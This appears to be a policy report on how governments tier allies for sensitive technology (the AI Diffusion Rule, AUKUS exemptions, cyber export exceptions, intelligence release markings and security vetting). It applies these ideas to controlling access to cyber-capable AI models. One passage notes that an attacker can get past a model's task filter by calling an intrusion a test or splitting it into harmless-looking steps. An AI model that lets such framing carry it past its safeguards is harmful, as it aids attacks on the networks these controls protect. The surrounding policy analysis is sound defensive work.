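The Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025 to control exports of advanced AI chips and, for the first time, the weights of some models. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* describes how the rule sorted countries into three groups. The top group of 18 allies, including Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, could buy chips with almost no restriction. Most countries were in a middle group that faced more restrictions, and those under a US arms embargo, such as China and Russia, could not buy the chips.

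The middle group faced limits on how many AI chips it could receive, which Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) gives in equivalents of Nvidia's H100, a common model. A company could receive about 1,700 a year without a licence, and a country could receive up to 50,000 between 2025 and 2027. Approved cloud providers could exceed the national cap if they met security standards, but could put no more than 7% of their AI computing power in any one middle-group country.

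The rule covered the weights of models trained with more than a set amount of computing power, except open-weight models. Nobody could send covered weights to an embargoed country. Elsewhere, only companies headquartered in top-group countries could store them, in data centres that met strict standards for cyber, physical and staff security. So a British company could have kept covered weights in a secure data centre in Warsaw, but a Polish company could not.

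A middle-group country could double its chip cap by signing an agreement with the United States. However, the rule provided no way to move into the top group and no criteria to explain why Poland, Portugal, Switzerland and Israel were outside it. India and Israel complained. The Carnegie Endowment recommended telling governments openly that promotion was possible, without listing the exact reforms required, so that Washington would keep some bargaining power.

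BIS announced on 13 May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, two days before it was due to take effect. It is hard to judge how much the allies' protests influenced this decision. BIS objected that the rule would damage relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status, but it also called the rule "overly complex, overly bureaucratic". Seven Republican senators had also complained that the rule would burden American companies and might lead buyers to choose cheap Chinese substitutes.

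A year later, BIS promoted the UAE within the older country groups in US export law. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) took the country off two lists of concern, for missiles and for chemical and biological weapons, and moved it into a favoured group alongside most NATO members. BIS cited the UAE's work on its own export controls, its military partnership with the United States and more than $1 trillion of investment in the American economy. Government agencies got chips without a licence, but commercial buyers had to be on an approved list. Two Emirati AI companies on that list have to become American companies by 6 April 2027 or apply again.

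### AUKUS and its excluded technologies

Under AUKUS, a security pact formed in 2021, the United States is helping Australia build nuclear-powered submarines, and both countries are developing other military technology with Britain. American arms rules slowed this work because most transfers needed a licence. In 2023 Congress ordered an exemption, provided the State Department first certified that Australia's and Britain's export controls were comparable to America's.

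Britain and Australia both changed their rules to qualify for an exemption from US export controls. In *When will AUKUS allies receive US export control exemptions?*, Harris (2024) reported that Britain had extended its controls to some sensitive information and that Australia had passed a new law in March 2024. The State Department still withheld certification that April. Senator James Risch called the decision "deeply misguided" and said it would further delay AUKUS. The exemption took effect in September 2024.

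The final version, in the State Department's *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2025), applies several tests to each transfer. The item or service must stay within the territory of the three countries. Both sender and recipient must be eligible. National government departments qualify automatically, American companies need a current registration with the State Department, and British and Australian companies must enrol as Authorized Users through a process their own governments help to run. The item must not be on the Excluded Technology List. The transfer must be worth less than the amount that legally requires notice to Congress, and it must not involve making certain major military equipment abroad.

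Companies can move up a tier by applying, and more than 700 British and Australian organisations had enrolled by December 2025. Technologies can also come off the excluded list, which the State Department has promised to review every year for the first five years. Other countries have no similar way to join. When a commenter asked the department to add Canada, it answered that Congress had not included Canada. Canadian buyers still have an older exemption with different conditions.

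The main complaint was about the list, which two Republican committee chairs thought was too long (Robertson 2024, *House leaders urge White House to share more tech with Australia, UK*). A congressional staff member said it excluded 20% of US defence exports to Australia and the UK by value, or 30% by number of licences. The State Department later checked three months of licence requests and found that the list would have ruled out about 18% of them. It processed those in 16.6 days on average. British and Australian officials often resented the delays, because the department nearly always approved their requests in the end. The high approval rate suggests the list covers much that is harmless, although allies presumably don't request what they expect to be refused.

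AUKUS makes finer distinctions than the other three systems. A company in one of the closest allied countries can still have no access, and even approved companies need a licence for some technologies.

### An existing tier list for hacking tools

The US Commerce Department already sorts foreign buyers of hacking tools. License Exception Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE) lets companies sell certain products for breaking into computers or monitoring networks without applying for a licence. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) created the exception in October 2021. BIS's *Information Security Controls* (2022) records that the bureau revised it the following May after public comments.

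The current text is in the eCFR's *Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE)*, the online edition of the federal regulations. An exporter has to work through roughly these questions:

1. Is the destination Cuba, Iran, North Korea or Syria? If so, ACE does not apply.
2. Is the buyer a government body in a country on any of five lists of concern? These cover national security, nuclear weapons, chemical and biological weapons, missiles, and arms embargoes. If so, ACE is generally unavailable. In a few such countries that also have a partly favoured status, the national computer emergency team may still receive tools to respond to an incident, and police may receive digital evidence in some cases.
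3. Is the buyer a private organisation in a country on the national security or arms embargo list, such as China? ACE is again generally unavailable, but there are exceptions for banks, insurers, health providers and subsidiaries of American companies, and for work on reporting flaws or responding to incidents.
4. Does the exporter know, or have reason to know, that someone will use the tool on a system without its owner's permission? If so, ACE does not apply, whoever the buyer is.

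ACE thus permits exports by default, with exceptions for particular buyers, and favours some kinds of organisation almost wherever they are. On the wording of the exception alone, a hospital in China can receive intrusion-testing software that a ministry in Israel cannot. This makes more sense as a way to protect hospitals, which have little use for such software except on their own networks, than as a way to reward allies.

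A utility is more likely to need a licence than a hospital, because a power or water company counts as a government buyer if a government owns 25% or more of it. BIS's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740* puts Moldova on two lists of countries of concern and gives it no favoured status, so a state-owned Moldovan grid operator would need a licence, as would the country's national emergency team.

Countries move up when BIS changes the lists, as it did for the UAE, which gained wider use of ACE. In *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2021), DLA Piper thought the original exception depended so heavily on the facts of each sale that it would help only a narrow set of exporters. The revised exception is still complex because a seller has to work out the buyer's country, ownership, sector and purpose.

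### Sorting by capability

Another approach, differential access, starts from what the model can do, whereas all these systems start from the recipient. It aims to arrange access so that defenders gain more than attackers, and it offers developers three broad policies depending on how dangerous the model is.

With a fairly weak model, the developer promotes access. It lets anyone use the model and may encourage important defenders to adopt it, for example by paying for their access. This approach suits a model no more capable than the open-weight models attackers can already download.

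With a stronger model, the developer gives different users different versions. The maker of a major operating system might get one with hardly any safeguards. A small security company might get one that writes an exploit to prove a flaw exists but will not plan an attack on a named target. Everyone else gets a version with the ordinary filters.

The third policy is to deny access by default. It applies to models that would give a small criminal group the abilities of a state, or find flaws so fast that the usual process of reporting and fixing them breaks down. A few vetted defenders may still use such a model. Alternatively, a government or developer could keep it in house and run simulated attacks for organisations that want to test their defences.

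A developer can choose between these policies by grading the model on an AISI scale from 0 (no skill) to 6 (the skills of a well-resourced state). The model's overall grade is its highest grade in any area, so a model that is a beginner at reconnaissance but matches a state at building exploits goes into the stricter class. Filters and other safeguards can lower the grade of the version that users receive.

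The developer then considers how much damage an attack on each user would cause and how well that user could handle the model. Cloud providers and operating system makers score high on both, so they come first. Water and power companies matter just as much but often lack skilled staff, so they need help as well as access. Independent researchers matter less as targets, but they can find flaws in widely used software.

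Anthropic's conduct in 2026 roughly fits this scheme. Project Glasswing began close to denial by default, and its October verification tiers were a form of managed access.

Unlike country tiers, capability tiers can keep up with a fast-moving technology. A developer can grade each new model as it comes out, while adding Canada to the AUKUS exemption would take an act of Congress. But a model's grade does not determine whether to give access to a skilled, important company whose government might order it to hand over its login. Differential access treats a user's location and foreign ties as one consideration among many, whereas a government deciding on exports will usually want to settle them first.

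### Five states under five tests

The choice of test changes who counts as a close ally. The table below shows how each test classifies the United Kingdom, Canada, France, Poland and Israel. It uses present-day facts, except for the Diffusion Rule entries, which use the country groups of January 2025. The third-party entries come from an NSA list among the Snowden documents. The ACE entries assume that the buyer is a government ministry.

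| State | UKUSA | Substantial progress | Diffusion Rule | AUKUS exemption | ACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Second party | Yes | Top group | Inside | Eligible |
| Canada | Second party | No | Top group | Outside | Eligible |
| France | Third party | Yes | Top group | Outside | Eligible |
| Poland | Third party | No | Middle group | Outside | Eligible |
| Israel | Third party | Unclear | Middle group | Outside | Mostly ineligible |

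Only Britain ranks at the top on every measure. Canada ranks above France on signals intelligence but below it on nuclear weapons. France and Poland are both in NATO and the European Union, and ACE treats them alike, but the Diffusion Rule put them in different groups. Israel's nuclear entry is unclear because the country has never confirmed that it has nuclear weapons.

Israel has one of the world's strongest cybersecurity industries, but its ministries do worst under ACE, the one test written for cyber tools. That is because ACE borrows its country lists from older controls, which list Israel over concerns about nuclear, missile and chemical or biological weapons. A hospital would be eligible in any of the five countries.

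None of the five tests measures how exposed a country's networks are, so Poland could suffer a wave of attacks on its water companies without its rating rising on any of them.

### Which tests suit a defensive model

A cyber-capable model does the most good where defences are weak, but several of these tests would direct it to countries with stronger defences. The clearest example is "substantial progress", which, applied to AI, would favour allies that can already build a comparable model. Sharing with them would add little danger, but they also need the least help. The UKUSA test has a different flaw, as a long partnership between spy agencies doesn't show whether a country's hospitals can patch their servers.

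Need alone is not a safe test for access either. Logins are easy to steal from an organisation with poor security, and a thief could then use the model to attack someone else. And if the model finds 300 flaws, a water company with two IT staff may be unable to fix many of them.

The solution is to test the account holder separately from the organisation whose systems it protects. A national emergency team, or a company that runs security for many clients, could hold the account and use the model on behalf of hospitals and utilities. The account holder would have to show strong security and reliable controls, much as Australia and Britain had to show comparable export controls. The hospitals and utilities would only have to show that they provide an essential service and have authorised the work. ACE's list of favoured buyers is a good starting point for the second test, but it should include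 power and water companies, whoever owns them.

Nationality would still matter, but more narrowly, because the supplier needs to know whether a government might seize an account or use it for attacks, and whether the country's courts would punish misuse. Britain, Canada, France and Poland would probably all pass. Among countries that pass, differences between account holders should count for more than differences between countries. Israel is harder to place because of its spyware industry, rather than its missiles. In 2021 the US Commerce Department put the Israeli company NSO Group on its trade blacklist for supplying tools that foreign governments used against journalists and activists, among others.

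The AUKUS list of excluded technologies would also need some changes. Its basic idea works well here, because an ally could use a model to find flaws without approval but would still need approval to plan a full intrusion. However, an average wait of 16.6 days is far too long when a model can turn a flaw into an exploit overnight, so account holders would need advance permission for emergency work.

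Some American officials would object that open criteria give away leverage, because Washington could not also ask for trade concessions or investment once allies knew exactly what they had to do. This objection has some force for chips, which a country mainly wants for its own economy, but less for a defensive model, because attackers can use an ally's unpatched network to reach the networks connected to it. Clear conditions can also get results that vague ones do not. Australia and Britain changed their export laws once they knew what Congress required, whereas India and Israel complained about the Diffusion Rule, which gave them nothing to work towards.

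## Markings that say who may see and pass on what

Once a government has sorted its partners, it has to tell its own staff what each one may see. Intelligence agencies do this by marking documents, usually paragraph by paragraph. The secrecy level reflects how much harm a leak would do, and a separate releasability caveat sets out which nationalities or countries may see the item. New Zealand may therefore be allowed to see a Top Secret report but not an unclassified one that is closed to all foreigners.

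### How to read a US marking

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the American intelligence agencies, sets the format. Under ODNI's *Intelligence Community Markings System Register and Manual* (2016), double slashes separate categories and single slashes separate markings within a category. An invented example for the top of a page would be:

TOP SECRET//SI//ORCON/REL TO USA, GBR, NZL

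| Part | Meaning | Decision behind it |
|---|---|---|
| TOP SECRET | The highest of three secrecy levels | A leak could do exceptionally grave damage to national security |
| SI | A compartment for "special intelligence", which comes from intercepted communications | Readers need separate approval on top of their clearance |
| ORCON | Originator control | The agency that produced the report must approve wider distribution |
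| REL TO USA, GBR, NZL | Releasability caveat | The originator has approved release to Britain and New Zealand, and to no other foreign country |

With this marking, London can read the report but cannot forward it to Canberra without asking. NOFORN would replace the REL TO list, since the two cannot appear together. Two milder markings are DISPLAY ONLY, which lets officials show an item to a foreign partner without leaving a copy, and RELIDO, which lets a trained disclosure officer decide on release without consulting the originator.

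The marking at the top of the page follows from the paragraph markings, and the most restrictive one applies. If one paragraph is open to Japan and New Zealand and another only to New Zealand, the page is open to New Zealand. If the lists have no country in common, the page becomes NOFORN. In one of the manual's examples, a page is marked NOFORN because one paragraph is open to the Five Eyes and another to ISAF, the former NATO-led force in Afghanistan. But all four of America's Five Eyes partners had troops in ISAF, so they could have read both paragraphs separately.

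Material also tends to be marked NOFORN when no one has decided whether it can be released. An analyst who reuses a classified paragraph in a finished report must mark it NOFORN if it has a control such as ORCON but no release decision. The same rule applies to information from a foreign government that arrives without a release marking. Only newer classified material with no such controls gets the less restrictive RELIDO marking by default.

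### Who approves release, and on what grounds

ODNI's *Foreign Disclosure and Release of Classified National Intelligence*, a directive the Federation of American Scientists dates to March 2013, reserves decisions about foreign release for government officials, namely the heads of intelligence agencies and the disclosure officers they appoint. In 2026, by contrast, Anthropic's staff made many of the equivalent decisions about Mythos. The directive also distinguishes disclosure, which means showing something to a foreign recipient, from release, which means giving them a copy to keep.

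A companion document, ODNI's *Criteria for Foreign Disclosure and Release of Classified National Intelligence*, sets out the grounds for sharing. Sharing must fit US policy and bring the United States an identifiable benefit, such as information in return or support for an alliance. The officer must also be confident that the recipient will protect the material about as well as the United States does, will not pass it on, and will use it only for the stated purpose, unless the originator agrees otherwise. In exceptional cases, officials may share with a partner whose security is probably inadequate if the expected benefit outweighs the damage from a likely leak.

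An originating agency should answer a routine request within seven working days. If it refuses, it must give written reasons, and the requester can propose different wording. The director of national intelligence settles disputes. ODNI's *Criteria and Conditions for Emergency Foreign Disclosure and Release* provides a separate route for emergencies. Only American agencies can appeal, so an ally has to find one willing to argue its case, much as allied hospitals depended on Anthropic to apply for a licence in June.

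The National Disclosure Policy, which has its own interagency committee, covers classified military information and divides it into eight categories, including weapons, training and military intelligence. For each country, a chart sets the highest secrecy level that officials may share in each category, and anything above that level needs an exception. A country might receive Secret material about training but nothing about how to manufacture a weapon.

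Officials can often avoid a refusal by writing a second version of the report. ODNI's *Classification Management and Control Markings System* (2013) tells originators to use the least restrictive controls that are sufficient and to separate the substance of a report from its sources and methods. One way to do this is with a tearline, a version that officials can detach from the full report and share more widely. An ally might learn from it that hackers are inside its port authority's network and which file to look for, but not how the NSA found out.

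Under the directive, readers should also challenge markings they think are wrong. This does little to help a foreign officer who cannot see the document.

### The third-party rule in a British court

Under the third-party rule, a service that receives intelligence from a partner may not give it to anyone else without the partner's consent. ODNI applies the rule to American agencies, which may not release material from a foreign service without that service's consent. The rule matters because a service shares less when it cannot predict who will end up with its information.

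The best-known test came in the case of Binyam Mohamed, an Ethiopian who had lived in Britain. Pakistan arrested him in 2002, and the United States later held him at Guantánamo Bay. He said that interrogators had tortured him in between. When he faced charges before a US military commission, he asked the High Court in London to order the British government to give his lawyers documents that could support his account. The court's 2008 judgment contained seven paragraphs summarising what American officials had told British intelligence about his treatment. The foreign secretary, David Miliband, fought to keep those paragraphs out of the public version. He argued that publishing them would break the "control principle", the British name for the rule, and that the United States might share less intelligence as a result.

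The Court of Appeal ordered publication on 10 February 2010. The judges thought the principle deserved great weight but was not absolutely binding on a court. The deciding factor was that an American federal court had already published findings about Mohamed's treatment, so the paragraphs revealed little. Without those findings, the government would probably have won. The White House complained that it had supplied the information in confidence, and Parliament later passed the Justice and Security Act 2013, which stops courts from ordering this kind of disclosure of sensitive intelligence.

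Although the ruling was narrow, it showed that a ministry can promise to honour a foreign supplier's marking but cannot promise that its courts will. The same problem would arise under an agreement on a cyber-capable model if, for example, a company sued over an attack and demanded the logs of a government's sessions.

Allies also use supplier control against the United States. The Atlantic Council's *By alienating its intelligence partners, the US risks losing more than trust* cites reports that Britain, Canada and Colombia may have stopped or adjusted intelligence sharing on suspected drug boats in the Caribbean because they doubted that American strikes on the boats were legal.

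### How NOFORN became a habit

ODNI's written policy favours sharing, but practice often does not. *Improving U.S. Intelligence Sharing with Allies and Partners* (Byman 2025), a study for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, is the most detailed recent account. It draws on more than 35 off-the-record interviews with current and former officials, diplomats and security experts, and takes most of its examples from Australia, Britain, Japan, Poland and South Korea. The interviews avoided sources and methods and concentrated on problems, so they probably make the system look worse than it is. Most interviewees also stressed how valuable American sharing was.

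Even so, the interviewees described NOFORN as the default in practice. The main reason is that an officer who shares something by mistake can be punished and occasionally prosecuted, while nobody suffers for withholding too much. Senior officials regularly order more sharing, but a busy analyst with little training in the rules still picks the safe option. One American official told Byman that the United States "does not have any info sharing policies at all", only security policies with exceptions.

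A marking meant to protect an ally's information can perversely exclude that ally. A foreign intelligence official reported that information from their own service later acquired a NOFORN label. ODNI's default for unmarked foreign material could cause this. Five Eyes officers posted to American agencies must often work in separate parts of the office. Efforts after 9/11 to bring agencies together made it harder to include allies, because a single agency could once let a cleared ally into the room, but now every agency present has a say and the strictest one prevails. An American official said that a release decision "can be a day, it can be a month".

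British and Australian officers serving in coalition headquarters in Iraq after 2003 had similar complaints. The main US secret network was closed to them, so they sometimes could not see plans they were helping to carry out or reports their own countries had contributed. Byman found that Britain and Australia now have special access to this network, and that staff can use a drop-down menu to quickly mark an item as releasable to Japan. Small software changes like this menu can evidently achieve some of what years of instructions from senior officials did not.

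*Navigating Challenges in Information Sharing*, a US naval postgraduate thesis that includes interviews with international officers, also found overclassification and uneven practice. The Atlantic Council's *A ten-step guide to transforming intelligence sharing with US allies* (2022) proposed dropping NOFORN for Australian, British, Canadian and New Zealand staff inside American agencies. None of this work can measure the harm from over-restriction, because nobody knows what allies would have done with information they never saw.

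Senior officials can also impose NOFORN deliberately. In August 2025, CBS News, citing anonymous officials, reported that the director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, had ordered agencies to withhold intelligence about the Russia-Ukraine peace talks from all foreign partners, including the Five Eyes. The order reportedly did not cover diplomatic information from outside the intelligence agencies, or the military intelligence that Ukraine was using in the war. A government has good reason to hide its negotiating position from allies with their own stake in the outcome. But a caveat on a whole subject also covers items that would pass the ordinary release test, including reports on Russia that European services could have checked.

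Sharing can expand quickly when leaders want it to. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the United States gave Ukraine and other European countries much more intelligence. Byman credits this with improving threat assessments and coordination. *Out of the Shadows* (Jones, 2026), a monograph on American disclosures between 2021 and 2024, concludes that this cooperation served vital US policy goals. The 2013 directive was already in force, which suggests that priorities and incentives had limited sharing more than the written rules had.

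Byman accepts that sharing more will lead to more leaks, some of them serious. One of the study's proposals is to release an item automatically if nobody has decided by a deadline, unless it carries significant extra codewords. This would reverse the incentive, because officials would have to act to withhold something.

### What could carry a marking in an AI system

A hosted model gives each user different answers, unlike a document, which is the same for every reader. A caveat could apply to the model version, a class of task, a session or an output.

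Marking the version is simplest, because the provider already controls which accounts can reach it. The 12 June order in effect marked two versions NOFORN. Marking a whole version has the same drawback as the marking at the top of a page, because one dangerous ability restricts everything else the model can do, including explaining how to install a patch. The marking would also need an exact version number, because the name "Mythos Preview" covered more than one checkpoint.

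Marking classes of task is closer to marking paragraphs. A provider could let every approved partner use a model to find bugs, fewer use it to build exploits, and almost none use it to plan full intrusions. The National Disclosure Policy's chart is a useful template, with tasks in place of its military categories. These limits are harder to enforce than markings on paper because a filter has to infer what the user is trying to do, and an attacker can call an intrusion a test or break it into harmless-looking steps.

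A session is one period of use under one account. Its marking could record the organisation asking, the systems it is working on, who authorised the work and when permission ends. This fits ODNI's preference for sharing for a specific purpose and a limited time. The session is also when a provider can check a user's identity. The provider can ask the user to prove control of a server, but will find it harder to tell who owns uploaded code.

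What people pass on is the model's output, and the provider loses control of it as soon as a user copies the text. The US Office of the Director of National Intelligence requires machine-readable markings so that agency systems can reject unmarked items, but companies in different countries have no shared system that does this. Incident responders instead use the Traffic Light Protocol, a voluntary set of labels. Red limits an item to the named recipients, amber to their organisation and sometimes its clients, and green to the wider security community, while clear sets no limits. The labels do not mention nationality, which is useful because the person who can fix a flaw may live in any country.

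ODNI normally requires anyone who reuses marked information to carry the marking over to the new document. If applied strictly to a model's findings, this rule would restrict the patch as well as the flaw, even though everyone needs access to the patch. ODNI's rule on compilation fits better because it allows a higher marking on a collection than on its parts. A provider could share individual flaws widely while restricting a list of every unpatched flaw in a country's power grid.

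Task and session markings would be most useful for daily use because they can separate defensive work from other work. Marking a whole model version makes sense mainly when the model is so dangerous that even its bug-finding needs tight control.

### One flaw, from discovery to an ally's patch

Suppose an American agency uses a cyber-capable model to find a flaw in a firewall that a privately owned Danish water company relies on. The model produces a description of the flaw, a temporary workaround and a working exploit. If the agency puts all three in one paragraph, the workaround will have to carry the same marking as the exploit. If it separates them immediately and marks the description and the workaround as releasable to Denmark, nobody will have to ask for permission to release them later.

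The report might go no further, because a separate US process decides whether to tell the manufacturer about a flaw or keep it for spying. If the decision is to tell, the report goes to the firewall's maker, and NOFORN would do the most damage at this step. The maker may be foreign, or an American company with foreign engineers. If the flaw is in open-source code, the maintainers may never have told anyone their nationality. A marking that keeps the report from the people who would fix the flaw prevents all users, including Americans, from getting a patch.

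Originator control is more useful at this stage. The agency and the maker can agree not to pass on the exploit until the patch is ready. This limits how many people could leak it, while everyone who has to work on the fix still has access.

Denmark's national cyber emergency team needs the workaround in the meantime. If release was approved in advance, the team can have it the same day. Otherwise, an American agency has to make a request on Denmark's behalf, and a routine answer can take seven working days. A list of exposed Danish firewalls could also be blocked, because ODNI's criteria generally bar giving a country intelligence about itself unless there is a clear and overriding benefit to the United States or the country requested the work, consented to it or helped produce it. A standing Danish request, made before an emergency, would remove this second obstacle.

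The emergency team then has to warn the water company. Under the directive, foreign recipients are mainly governments and international bodies. Private foreigners with no link to a state count only if the director of national intelligence designates them. The company therefore depends on the emergency team, which needs the originator's consent to pass anything on. If the company's IT contractor is Swedish, sharing the warning with the contractor may also require consent. A caveat allowing release to "operators of affected systems and their contractors" would remove both delays.

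Publishing a patch reveals the flaw it fixes, so a caveat on the flaw has little purpose after that. The exploit should stay restricted for longer because many machines will still be unpatched.

### Why a nationality caveat failed in June 2026

NOFORN works inside an intelligence agency because the agency checks people's citizenship before clearing them, and its systems can compare that record with a document's marking. Anthropic had no comparable check on its customers when the 12 June order arrived. CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) points out that the order did not require a general shutdown. But the company could not be sure of excluding foreigners without one.

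After the order, the law firm Greenberg Traurig told AI developers and their customers to consider whether they needed controls to establish users' nationality (*AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). Checking passports at sign-up would solve only part of the problem, because many people may share a business account and an automated program can send requests with no person at the keyboard. A provider would also have to track immigration status, because NOFORN excludes everyone who is not a US citizen, while export law treats lawful permanent residents like citizens.

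Commerce's private letters usually avoid this difficulty. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), the department has regularly used them to require licences for chip exports to specific buyers in China. A company can check a list of buyers against its contracts, but it could not do this with "any foreign national", a category whose breadth Just Security called unprecedented. The 26 June letter went back to naming organisations.

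REL TO also works through institutions. When the United States releases a report to Britain, the British government decides which of its cleared staff will read it. A caveat on a hosted model could similarly name an approved organisation, which would keep a record of its users and tag their sessions as coming from it. The provider would then have to recognise only the organisation, but it would have to trust the organisation's checks on its staff. A thief with a stolen login would appear to be a member of staff.

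## Vetting partners, and the leaks that vetting missed

An approved organisation decides which of its staff may read a secret report or use a restricted model. The supplier has to rely on that decision, so it looks at how the organisation checks its people and protects its systems, and at the laws of the country where the organisation operates. Vetting covers all of these checks, before and during access.

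### The person, the organisation and the state

A security clearance is a government's decision that it can trust a person with secrets up to a certain level. The easiest way to vet someone is to look up their name in the security service's files and object only if something turns up. Britain relied on this method, known as negative vetting, until the early 1950s. It then added positive vetting for its most sensitive posts, investigating every candidate whether or not it had a file on them.

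The Tripartite Security Working Group (1952), made up of American, British and French officials, described the new vetting procedure. Candidates filled in a questionnaire and named two referees. The candidate's department wrote to both referees, searched the candidate's official records for signs of weak character, and in a minority of cases sent investigators to make enquiries. Heads of department also had to know the attitudes and habits of staff in key posts, because people can change after they receive a clearance.

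An organisation needs its own approval, because a cleared engineer is still a risk at a company with an open network. Officials check the organisation's buildings, computer networks and ownership, and whether it keeps records of who has seen what.

A state can keep its promises to protect another country's secrets only if its laws let it bar people from sensitive posts, investigate leaks and punish leakers. Governments usually set out these promises in a general security agreement, which covers all the classified information they exchange. *Council Decision 2007/274/JHA* (Council of the European Union, 2007) approved the EU's agreement with the United States, which has articles on personnel clearances, building security, release to contractors, and visits to each other's facilities.

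Visits are useful because a clearance can mean different things in different countries, and the certificate alone doesn't show the differences. In late 1952 the Tripartite Security Working Group spent about a week in each of Washington, London and Paris, and toured aircraft factories as well as government offices. The French explained that no law allowed them to dismiss an official for political opinions. Their prime minister had instead told ministries to keep people they considered subversive away from secrets. France had also extended its law on crimes against the state's external security to protect its NATO allies.

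### How Japan changed its laws

Japan slowly improved its standing with its allies by changing its laws. In 2007, Japanese police found secret data on Aegis, an American naval missile-defence system, at a petty officer's home. That August, Japan and the United States signed a security agreement. It required Japan to handle American military secrets as the United States does, according to Japan Press Weekly's *Japan and U.S. sign agreement on military secrecy* (2007). Japan Press Weekly objected that this would infringe the public's right to know.

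Japan signed the UK Government's *Agreement between the Government of the United Kingdom of Great Britain* (2013) in July 2013, but its parliament didn't pass a secrets law providing for security clearances and prison terms of up to ten years until that December. An ally may therefore sign a security agreement before all the laws behind it are in place.

The 2013 law covered defence, diplomacy, espionage and counterterrorism, but left out less sensitive economic information. A second law, passed in May 2024, was meant to fill this gap (Anderson Mori & Tomotsune, 2024). Asia Business Daily's *"Only Those Who Pass Evaluation"* lists electric power, telecommunications, finance, semiconductors and AI among the sectors it covers. The law also provides for security clearances for contractors' employees. Japanese Law Translation's *Summary of the Act on the Protection and Utilization of Critical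 Economic* gives the maximum penalty for a leak as five years in prison, a fine of 5 million yen, or both.

One motive for Japan's clearance system was access, since firms without clearances risked exclusion from joint research with allies, according to TIMEWELL, a Japanese company that writes about the law for businesses. When the system started in May 2025, Associated Press of Pakistan's *Japan launches economic security clearance system amid privacy woes* reported that critics thought the background checks might invade people's privacy. The reform is also incomplete, because in July 2026 Japan still had no single law making espionage in general a crime, according to Hamamoto (2026).

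Japan did not have a clearance system that covers AI until nearly 18 years after its agreement with Washington. Anthropic released four restricted models in seven months of 2026, so an ally in Japan's position would need provisional access while it changes its laws, perhaps for a few named organisations with good security.

### Klaus Fuchs, accepted on Britain's word

Klaus Fuchs, a German physicist and communist, fled to Britain in 1933 and joined its atomic bomb project in 1941. MI5, Britain's domestic security service, had concerns about him, but *‘What did you do to them Klaus?’* (Kassimeris and Price, 2023) records that he received clearance after Rudolf Peierls, the physicist who had recruited him, vouched for him. Britain put winning the war first and cleared many scientists whose politics would have ruled them out in peacetime.

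In 1943 Fuchs went to the United States with a British team to work on the Manhattan Project. He gave the Soviet Union detailed information about the plutonium bomb's design, and the first Soviet bomb, tested in 1949, was nearly a copy.

The Americans had not vetted Fuchs themselves. According to the FBI's file on him, General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, accepted an assurance that British security had cleared the whole team. His organisation never asked the FBI to investigate any of its members. When Fuchs came back for a visit in 1947, the US Atomic Energy Commission cleared him 16 days after the date of the British request, and the FBI could find no record that anyone had sent it his name. A check might have helped by then, because the FBI later found his name on a captured German list of communists and Soviet agents.

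It is hard to know whether a second investigation would have caught Fuchs. MI5 watched him for several months in 1947 and found nothing, because he had temporarily stopped meeting his Soviet contacts. American codebreakers exposed him two years later by reading Soviet messages.

A British court sentenced Fuchs to 14 years in March 1950. The FBI then proposed that foreign services send a written report on each person they cleared, and that the person fill in a questionnaire for the FBI. Britain introduced positive vetting, partly to show Washington that it was serious about security.

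Historians disagree about how much the case damaged relations. Kassimeris and Price describe the effect as hugely detrimental. *What's the Context?* (2020), by UK Foreign Office historians, argues that the fundamentals of the relationship survived, although the arrest halted atomic talks between the United States, Britain and Canada. There was less cooperation to lose because American law had already ended most nuclear sharing in 1946.

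The two countries also quarrelled over the investigation. The FBI wanted to question Fuchs to find his American contacts, but could not do so until 20 May, 11 weeks after his trial. British rules restricted interviews with prisoners, and MI5 wanted its own interrogator to regain Fuchs's confidence first. A supplier that relies on a partner's vetting should agree in advance how it will get evidence and access to suspects after a leak.

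### A. Q. Khan at a centrifuge contractor

Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands founded URENCO in the early 1970s to enrich uranium in gas centrifuges, fast-spinning cylinders that separate its isotopes. Their treaty set common security rules. In 1972 a Dutch engineering firm working for the project hired Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist with only a low-level clearance.

The firm did not keep Khan within the limits of that clearance. In 1974 he spent 16 days at the enrichment plant in Almelo translating secret German centrifuge designs. A colleague became suspicious after seeing classified drawings at Khan's home and warned their managers. The firm moved Khan to less sensitive work in 1975, but he left for Pakistan that December with centrifuge designs and knowledge of the companies that made the parts.

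Pakistan used this knowledge to enrich uranium for nuclear weapons, and Khan's network later sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. A Dutch court convicted Khan in his absence in 1983, but an appeal court overturned the verdict on a procedural point. In 1984 a group of nuclear supplier states added detailed descriptions of centrifuge equipment to its export control list, but by then Pakistan had bought many of the parts it needed.

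The German designs leaked through a contractor in the Netherlands, so vetting a partner has to include vetting its suppliers. A stricter clearance for Khan would have made little difference if his employer had ignored it.

### Insiders in Canada and the United States

In 2007 Jeffrey Delisle, a Canadian naval intelligence officer, walked into the Russian embassy in Ottawa and offered to sell secrets. For more than four years he copied reports from a network that all the Five Eyes countries used, which let him betray American and British secrets as well as Canadian ones. He had a top-secret clearance when he started, and later checks did not detect his spying. His office computer let him copy files onto a disk. A tip from the FBI led to his arrest in January 2012, and he received a 20-year sentence. Canada tightened its procedures afterwards under pressure from its allies.

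Edward Snowden, a contractor at an NSA site in Hawaii, gave journalists a large collection of secret documents in 2013. A committee of the US House of Representatives later estimated that he had taken 1.5 million. The collection included British intelligence documents, and an official told a London court that police had seized about 58,000 of them from a journalist's partner.

A private company carried out Snowden's last background check in 2011. A federal review found that the company's investigators had not verified his account of an earlier security violation and had interviewed few people who knew him. His job as a system administrator also gave him access to far more files than he needed. The NSA then began requiring two people for some administrators' tasks, but in 2016 the Pentagon's inspector general found that the agency had not fully carried out its planned reforms.

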